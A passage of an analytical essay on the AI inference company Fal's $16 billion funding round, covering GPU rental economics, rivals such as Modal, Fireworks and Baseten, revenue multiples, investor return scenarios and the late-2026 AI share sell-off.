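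Fal had faced a milder version of the problem before. In September 2025 Gur described what TBPN Digest calls an "H100 crunch". Companies that train models typically reserve large groups of GPUs for months. Fal instead added capacity as needed, calling one supplier after another and asking for whatever was free. If they all said no, Fal took that as a signal to stock up.

This is a cheap way to buy computing when suppliers have chips to spare. It works badly in a general shortage, because everybody turns to the same suppliers, who serve customers with reservations first. Whether Fal still bought this way in 2026 is unclear, but if it did, that would help explain what happened that summer.

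By October Fal may have had more computing capacity to spare. It cut the price of a new model, FLUX 3 Max, by 75%, which a company still turning customers away has little reason to do. But FLUX 3 Max may need so few chips that the discount hardly strained capacity, or Black Forest Labs may have shared the cost.

### What chips cost to rent

Fal's October price list has H100s at $2.49 to $4.50 an hour. Its home page advertises a single starting price of $1.89 for H100s, H200s and B200s. That price most likely applies to the H100, the oldest of the three, and a B200 probably costs considerably more. Fal charges its customers these prices, so it presumably pays its own suppliers less.

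The price of computing depends as much on the supplier as on the chip. Gur told Sequoia Capital in December 2025 that the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, sometimes charge two or three times as much as "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs. He said this was because the big clouds offer better service and fewer breakdowns, and their shareholders expect a certain profit margin. He added that the big clouds can fill their data centres at high prices while chips are scarce, whereas the neoclouds compete with each other on price.

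Fal accepts the extra trouble of spreading its work over dozens of data centres partly because of this gap. At $5 an hour, the chip time for the example clip cost 28 cents. At $12.50 an hour, it would cost 69 cents, and Fal would lose money on every discounted sale. But cheap suppliers vary in quality. Gur values experience in running data centres and is more sceptical of companies that have switched from Bitcoin mining to renting out GPUs.

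Older chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, as the A100, the H100's predecessor, steadily did. But by September 2025 the price of renting H100s at short notice had stopped falling and begun to rise, according to Gur. He also pointed to Microsoft's roughly $20 billion deal for capacity from the neocloud Nebius. A year earlier, he said, few people would have put Nebius among the leading suppliers, so Microsoft must have had few better options. That evidence is more than a year old, but Fal's trouble in the summer of 2026 suggests that computing was still hard to get.

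A B200 that costs twice as much per hour as an H100 still makes clips more cheaply if it takes less than half the time. Taskaya told Latent Space that in September 2025 Fal ran most of its work on H100s because they gave the best performance for the money, while five engineers wrote kernels for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Yurtseven hoped Blackwell would become the better value within a couple of months. By August 2026 H3 Max was running on Blackwell systems, so Blackwell had evidently become the better value for at least some models.

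### Renting or owning

Fal could also buy chips. In a hypothetical example, a GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the server and the network, and lasts four years. Electricity, space and maintenance cost $5,000 a year. The chip costs its owner an average of $17,500 a year, or about $2 an hour, whether or not it is in use.

If a similar chip rents for $3 an hour and the renter can return it at any time, $17,500 pays for about 5,800 hours, or two-thirds of a year. Owning the chip saves money only if a company needs it for more of the year than that. Fal needs some of its chips around the clock and others only during the day or just after a popular release, so owning some and renting the rest would make sense.

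The calculation depends heavily on how long the chip stays useful. If a much better chip makes it uncompetitive after two years instead of four, the owner's cost rises to $3.42 an hour and renting at $3 is always cheaper. If rents go up, as they did for the H100, buying becomes more attractive. The buyer also has to pay the $50,000 at the start, with money that could have gone into engineers or marketing.

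A long reservation is a compromise in which the customer commits to paying for, say, a year or two in return for a lower price and a chip that nobody else can take. The cloud company still owns the chip and carries the risk after the contract ends, but until then the customer can't hand it back if demand falls.

Fal has mostly rented its computing capacity, and at least until late 2025 it avoided long commitments. It seems to own some equipment, since Taskaya mentioned deploying racks for its file-delivery network, but he didn't mention owning GPUs. After the summer of 2026, Fal has good reason to reserve more capacity, but it is unknown whether it plans to. Reports that it will spend the new money on "computing power" could mean flexible rental, reservations or its own chips.

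### What the new money could buy

The $1.3 billion is for more computing power and a larger team, according to Stanciuc. "The more scale you have, the more likely you are to win," Gur said. Tech.eu reports that the Series E and Series F money will also support research, including work to improve model performance, and help Fal find uses in more industries. Fal had similar plans for the December 2025 round, but Sacra also lists acquisitions and a small fund to invest in generative media startups. If Fal still has such plans, it could use some of the new money to buy or invest in other companies.

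As an upper bound, suppose Fal spent the whole $1.3 billion on GPUs. At its advertised starting price of $1.89 an hour, renting one GPU costs $16,556 a year, so the money would rent about 78,500 of them for a year. At the $5 an hour assumed here for newer chips, it would rent about 29,700. Fal could instead buy 26,000 chips at a hypothetical price of $50,000 each and keep them after the year ended, but it would also have to pay for electricity.

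| Price per GPU-hour | GPUs for one year |
|---|---|
| $1.89, Fal's advertised starting price | 78,500 |
| $2.49, its lowest H100 price in October | 59,600 |
| $4.50, its standard H100 price in October | 33,000 |
| $5.00, assumed for newer chips | 29,700 |

The 29,700 newer GPUs can produce more clips than the 78,500 at $1.89 if each newer chip is more than about 2.6 times as fast.

Fal won't spend the money this way, because its customers already pay for much of the computing they use. If computing costs Fal half its revenue (another guess), then at $800 million in revenue it spends $400 million a year on computing. Doubling its capacity would cost another $400 million a year until new customers arrived to pay for it, and the new money would cover that for more than three years. So the money lets Fal have chips ready before demand appears, which it lacked in the summer. It may also help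 Fal get long reservations, since a supplier will want to be confident that a customer can pay for two years.

Fal's staff is a much smaller expense than computing. If each of its 185 employees costs $400,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, the total is $74 million a year. Doubling the staff would add the same amount, less than 6% of the $1.3 billion raised.

Fal's research costs are harder to estimate. In September 2025 Taskaya guessed that a Chinese lab could train an open video model for a couple of million dollars. The best models of 2026 almost certainly cost far more, but Fal retrains finished models, which takes much less computing than training from scratch. $100 million would pay for about fifty models at his 2025 figure, or about five if each cost ten times as much, so Fal could afford to train several of its own.

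## Rivals and what a $16 billion price assumes

Fal's rivals also have new money for chips. Fal, Modal, Fireworks and Baseten together raised about $8 billion in five rounds between June and December 2026. The other three don't specialise in media, but they need the same chips and many of the same engineers, so their valuations are the best available check on Fal's.

### Modal, Fireworks and Baseten

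Modal is close to what Fal's founders first set out to build. Programmers write ordinary Python, and Modal finds machines to run it in a pool of chips from several clouds. Fal dropped that idea for pictures. Besides inference, Modal sells training and "sandboxes", sealed-off environments where coding agents can run unchecked code. Stanciuc (2026), in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*, reports that Accel led the October round, which valued Modal at $15.75 billion. That is 3.4 times its $4.65 billion valuation five months earlier and less than 2% below Fal's. Modal's founder, Bernhardsson (2026), says in *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* that usage tripled over the same five months.

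Fireworks, founded in 2022 by former Meta and Google engineers, runs open models for other companies and then helps them tune those models on their own data (Dina, 2026, *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence*). It handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, over 95% of them from models specialised for a customer, according to Fireworks' *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*. In July it raised $1.5 billion at a $17.5 billion valuation. Reuters' *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding* (2026) reports that the money is for more engineers and more computing capacity. Fal plans to spend on the same two things.

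By October, Fireworks was in early talks to raise another round at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, according to 智东西's *黄仁勋投的复旦女学霸，又要融资了！估值冲刺2688亿* (2026), a Chinese article that relays Business Insider's reporting. Less than two weeks earlier, Fireworks had disclosed that an intruder used internal credentials to get in and may have exposed a few customers' API keys.

Baseten sells software and computing for running AI models in finished products, mostly open models and customers' own. Bloomberg reported on 30 October that it was about to raise roughly $2 billion in two tranches, at valuations of $26 billion and $30 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*. On 3 December, Baseten announced that it had raised $3 billion at those two prices, according to Faisal (2026), in *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation*.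 Webrazzi's Turkish report, *Baseten, 30 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 3 milyar dolar yatırım aldı* (2026), gives the same figures. The average price was below $30 billion, but the exact figure is unknown because the split between the tranches isn't public.

Several investors own shares in more than one of these companies. Nvidia has backed Fal, Fireworks and Baseten; Bessemer has backed Fal and Fireworks; and Sound Ventures has backed Fal and Baseten. These investors can profit from growth across the field even if Fal doesn't beat the others, so Bessemer's decision to invest at a $16 billion valuation is better evidence that it believes in the inference market than that it expects Fal to win.

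### What investors paid for a dollar of revenue

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annualised revenue. Investors use it for young companies, which often have no profit to compare.

| Company and round | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fal, April 2026 | $8 billion | $400 million in February, by Sacra's estimate | 20 |
| Baseten, June 2026 | $13 billion | $600 million in March, by Sacra's estimate | 22 |
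| Fireworks, July 2026 | $17.5 billion | Over $1 billion | Under 17.5 |
| Modal, October 2026 | $15.75 billion | Over $1 billion | Under 16 |
| Fal, October 2026 | $16 billion | $800 million, undated | 20 |
| Baseten, December 2026 | $26 billion to $30 billion | Perhaps $1.8 billion | 14 to 17 |

The $1.8 billion revenue in the last row is a guess. It is three times the March estimate, because Baseten says its recurring revenue has tripled since the June round. Revenue probably grew between March and June, which would make both the June and December multiples lower than the table shows. Baseten's multiple has fallen since June whatever its revenue was then, because revenue tripled while the valuation rose at most 2.3-fold.

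On these figures, Fal's price doubled between April and October because its revenue did, leaving its valuation at the same multiple of revenue. That multiple has been roughly steady since early 2025. It was about 20 in February 2025 and 16 in both July and December of that year, based mostly on Sacra's revenue estimates. From the end of 2024 to the undated $800 million revenue figure, revenue and valuation both grew 32-fold, with the valuation rising from about $500 million to $16 billion.

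So the $16 billion valuation doesn't look like the result of sudden enthusiasm. But it is odd that Fal's multiple is higher than Modal's, because investors normally pay more for faster growth. Modal says it has grown more than 15-fold in a year, while Fal's revenue rose about eightfold between July 2025 and whenever it reached $800 million.

The simplest explanation is that the $800 million figure was out of date by October. Stanciuc dates it only to "earlier this year". If Fal reached that level at the end of June and then grew 9% a month, it was at $1.13 billion when the round closed, and the multiple was 14. At 18% a month, the pace of early 2026, it was at $1.55 billion and the multiple was 10. Even growth of about 6% a month would have given Fal the same multiple as Modal. The April figure has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it compares an April price with February revenue.

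Revenue multiples also don't account for differences in gross margin. Fireworks has a gross margin of about 50%, according to Sacra, so its investors paid up to 35 times gross profit. Fal's investors would have paid 40 times gross profit if its margin were the same, or 57 times if payments to model makers left it with only 35 cents of each dollar of revenue.

### Rivals in images and video

Replicate's service is the most similar to Fal's Model APIs. Developers publish models on it, and others call them through one interface. Sacra counts more than 16,000 models there but says Replicate charges more per second of computing than Fal. The extra models probably matter little, since few of the models on Fal are in active use at any moment.

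Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites from data centres in hundreds of cities, announced in November 2025 that it would buy Replicate. Cloudflare has a huge number of paying developers and a network close to most internet users. Being near users could help Replicate with live video, but only if Cloudflare puts enough powerful chips in those data centres.

Runpod, one of the smaller hosts, competes on price and gets some of its chips from outside owners. Its service may be good enough for a hobbyist or a studio that can wait, but a company like Canva, whose users are waiting for a picture, is likely to pay more for reliable machines.

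The general inference companies also compete in this market. Modal advertises image, video and audio inference, and Bernhardsson names Runway as a customer that generates video on Modal "in every region of the world". Fal's Serverless product is meant for companies like Runway, which has its own model, heavy traffic and users who expect a quick result. Runway's use of Modal shows that a media company can get what it needs from a host that doesn't specialise in media.

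The large cloud providers sell media models too. Google offers Veo through its own cloud, Amazon began selling Luma's Ray2 video model in 2025, and Microsoft added Black Forest Labs' FLUX models the same year. Many big companies have already committed to spending a minimum amount each year with one of these providers, and buying a video model there counts toward that minimum without requiring a new contract or security review. But these providers often charge far more for chips, and a customer who wants models from nine makers may not find them all in one cloud.

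Google's AI Futures Fund took part in Fal's Series C, according to Sacra. Fal also resells Google's Veo models, while Google's cloud business competes with Fal for customers. For now, Google seems to regard Fal as a useful way to showcase its models, but it could change its mind without losing much.

Model makers also compete with Fal through their own services. Runway sells access to its video models through its own API and, according to Sacra, keeps them exclusive. A maker that does this keeps the full price of each clip and can tune the model and the serving software together, but it has to find its own customers.

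### What would double the investors' money

Suppose the October investors want to double their money by late 2031. That is a return of about 15% a year, which is modest for venture investors, who need their successes to pay for the companies that fail. The revenue Fal would need depends on these assumptions:

- The $16 billion includes the new money, and Fal issues enough new shares over the five years to dilute existing holders by 15%. For each share to double in price, the company has to be worth $32 billion ÷ 0.85, or $37.6 billion.
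- By 2031 growth has slowed and the stock market values Fal at 25 times its yearly profit after tax. It then needs a profit of $1.5 billion, or $2 billion before tax at a rate of 25%.
- Fal's gross margin is 50%, like Fireworks'. Staff, research and sales take another 25% of revenue, which leaves an operating margin of 25%.

To make a $2 billion profit at a 25% margin, Fal would need $8 billion of revenue. That is ten times the reported $800 million and would take growth of 58% a year for five years. If revenue was really running at $1.13 billion a year in October, the required growth drops to 48% a year.

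The next table keeps the first assumption and the tax rate, and varies the other two.

| Operating margin | Revenue needed at 15 times profit | At 25 times | At 35 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $22.3 billion | $13.4 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 25% | $13.4 billion | $8.0 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 35% | $9.6 billion | $5.7 billion | $4.1 billion |

Fal recently grew eightfold in about a year, so 59% annual growth would be a sharp slowdown. But few companies this size sustain that rate for five years, and even the easiest case in the table requires 39% a year.

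Margin matters about as much as growth. If Fal's other spending stays at 25% of revenue, it needs $5.7 billion of revenue at a 60% gross margin, but $13.4 billion at 40%. Fireworks has told investors it is aiming for 60% by using its GPUs more efficiently. Fal may find that harder because it also pays licence fees, which more efficient GPU code doesn't reduce. But 25% of revenue is a lot for a company with 185 people to spend on staff, research and sales. If Fal stays that lean, its operating margin could be higher than assumed here.

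Fal reports more than 50 million creations a day, counting pictures and clips, according to Sacra. At February's annualised revenue of $400 million, that is roughly 2 cents each, so most of them must be cheap images. At the same average price, $8 billion of revenue would require about a billion creations a day. More video would raise the average price and lower that number, while falling prices would raise it. If like-for-like prices drop 20% a year for five years, volume has to grow about thirtyfold to bring in ten times the revenue.

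The investors also have some protection that the scenario leaves out. If Fal sold itself for $5 billion, their 8.1% would be worth about $400 million as ordinary shares. If they hold the usual preferred shares, they could claim their $1.3 billion back instead. That protection usually disappears if the company goes public, because preferred shares then convert into ordinary ones.

### Does size make Fal hard to beat?

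Gur justifies the round by arguing that scale decides who wins. A bigger host can get chips more cheaply and reliably. With more chips, it can handle the rush when a new model comes out, so makers bring their models to it first. More models attract more developers, whose spending pays for more chips. Sacra describes the middle of this loop as a network effect, in which model makers and developers attract each other. The second argument is that media models need their own engineering, so a company that has worked only on them since 2022 should stay ahead of one that mostly serves text.

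The argument that Fal's size gets it cheaper chips is weaker than it sounds, because Fal is large only for a media host, and chip suppliers don't care whether a customer makes videos or text. Baseten has raised $4.5 billion since June, more than three times as much as Fal did in October, and its chief executive, Tuhin Srivastava, plans to buy data centre capacity, according to Faisal. If the cheapest chips go to the biggest buyer, Fal won't get them. The new money can still get Fal out of the position it was in last summer, when it had customers but lacked the chips to serve them.

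The loop between models and developers has better evidence. Black Forest Labs has its own API and still worked with Fal on a faster FLUX 3, and MiniMax welcomed H3 Max although it competes with MiniMax's own service. Neither company had much reason to support Fal's versions unless Fal brings customers they can't easily reach. But these are only two of many model makers, and both are small next to Google or ByteDance.

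Fal's customers can probably leave more easily than those of Fireworks or Baseten. Blackbird, an Australian venture firm that invested in Baseten, argues in *Baseten* that inference customers get harder to move over time. The host uses data from the customer's product to improve the customer's model, so "customer stickiness compounds with every model iteration." That is believable for Fireworks and Baseten, whose customers run models tuned on data nobody else has. It applies poorly to Fal's catalogue, where every customer calls the same models and many of the models are available elsewhere. A developer who uses only H3 can move to another host by changing an address, a key and a few field names.

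A customer who chains 14 models together will find it harder to switch hosts, because another host may offer only ten of them. But such a customer can also move one model at a time. By Fal's own figure, half of the image and video generation on Quora's Poe runs on Fal, so the other half runs elsewhere. Every large customer that splits its work this way has a second supplier ready if Fal raises prices or runs out of chips again.

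Net dollar retention would help a lot here. It is what last year's customers spend this year divided by what they spent last year, so 150% means the same customers now spend 50% more. Blackbird calls Baseten's among the strongest it has seen in a decade but gives no figure, and Fal's isn't public either. Usage-based companies can score very well on this measure during a boom even if their customers could easily leave, so a high figure wouldn't mean much unless it lasted a few years.

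Prices for text models are already low. Fireworks' figures imply that it earns about 7 cents per million tokens ($1 billion a year spread over 40 trillion tokens a day, both minimums), and Baseten charges a penny per million for its small joey-1 model. Prices for media models are higher and less settled, but Fal undercut MiniMax on H3 in August and offered FLUX 3 Max at launch for a quarter of its list price in October. A host confident of keeping its customers wouldn't need to do that, although launch discounts are also a normal way to get people to try a new model.

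Revenue can hold up as clips get cheaper because customers can make more of them. A studio makes a few hundred clips when each costs a dollar, but at ten cents an app can make one for every user. But Fal keeps the saving only until other hosts catch up.

Fal's own head of engineering estimates that this takes six months at most, and a fast open version of H3 followed Fal's within a week. Baseten publishes a guide to the optimisations that image models need. Sacra puts Fal's reported speed advantage over standard implementations at two to three times and warns that margins will suffer as models and hosts converge. Fal seems to be very good at this specialised engineering, but it has to regain its advantage with every release, so I would be wary of any valuation that treats that advantage as permanent.

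Direct selling by model makers is probably the most serious threat. If the best video model of 2028 is available only from its maker, Fal can't serve it, however fast its systems are. Runway already works this way. It still rents its computing from a host, so there would still be a need for companies like Fal, but direct selling pushes them toward renting out machines. That business has thinner margins than selling finished clips, and the scenario above depends heavily on margins.

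The price therefore seems defensible if demand for generated media keeps growing by around half every year and the good models stay spread across many makers who want help selling them. Recent growth makes the first condition easy to believe for a year or two, but the second is outside Fal's control.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

Fal closed the round in October and announced it on 3 November. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about how AI companies would pay for their data centres, what they would earn on them, and whether the Democrats' win in the midterm elections would slow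 construction.

Chip stocks did worse, with the PHLX index of chip companies losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Some of that fall came while Fal's round was still open, so the investors may have seen it begin, but they agreed on a price before the worst of it.

Fal is still called a $16 billion company because nobody has set a new price. A public company's value changes with every trade, but a private company's shares may go months without a sale, so its headline valuation stays where the last round left it. Funds that own the shares revise their own estimates, commonly every quarter, but they rarely announce them and have some freedom in how they calculate them. T. Rowe Price could be an exception, because American mutual funds have to put a current value on everything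 they own and regularly publish their holdings. If one of its mutual funds bought the Fal shares, outsiders will eventually be able to see the fund's estimate of their value.

Public stocks are not a very good guide to Fal's value, but if it had fallen in line with the Nasdaq it would be about $14 billion, and in line with chip stocks, about $12 billion. Fal buys computing power, so a chip glut that hurts Nvidia's shareholders could lower Fal's costs. But if chip stocks fell because investors expect less demand for AI, Fal would lose customers too. Revenue growth of 9% a month would also make up for a 25% cut in the multiple in a little over three months.

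A slump in public markets affects private companies slowly. Late-stage investors compare prices with those of listed shares, and they eventually need public investors to buy their stakes. Baseten, whose chief executive says it is working toward a listing, is the first real test since the market fell. It closed its round four weeks after the worst day, at the two prices reported in October, and raised about $1 billion more than first expected. Faisal also reports that on the same day Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, raised more than $3 billion at a $78 billion valuation.

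Private investors were evidently still interested in early December. Baseten's price is weaker evidence of this than the amount it raised, because the two sides had probably agreed on the price before the shares fell, and investors who back out of agreed terms damage their reputation with founders. The Nasdaq dropped again the day after Baseten's announcement, to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026). A round negotiated from scratch with the Nasdaq at that level would be a better test, and the one Fireworks was discussing in October may provide it.
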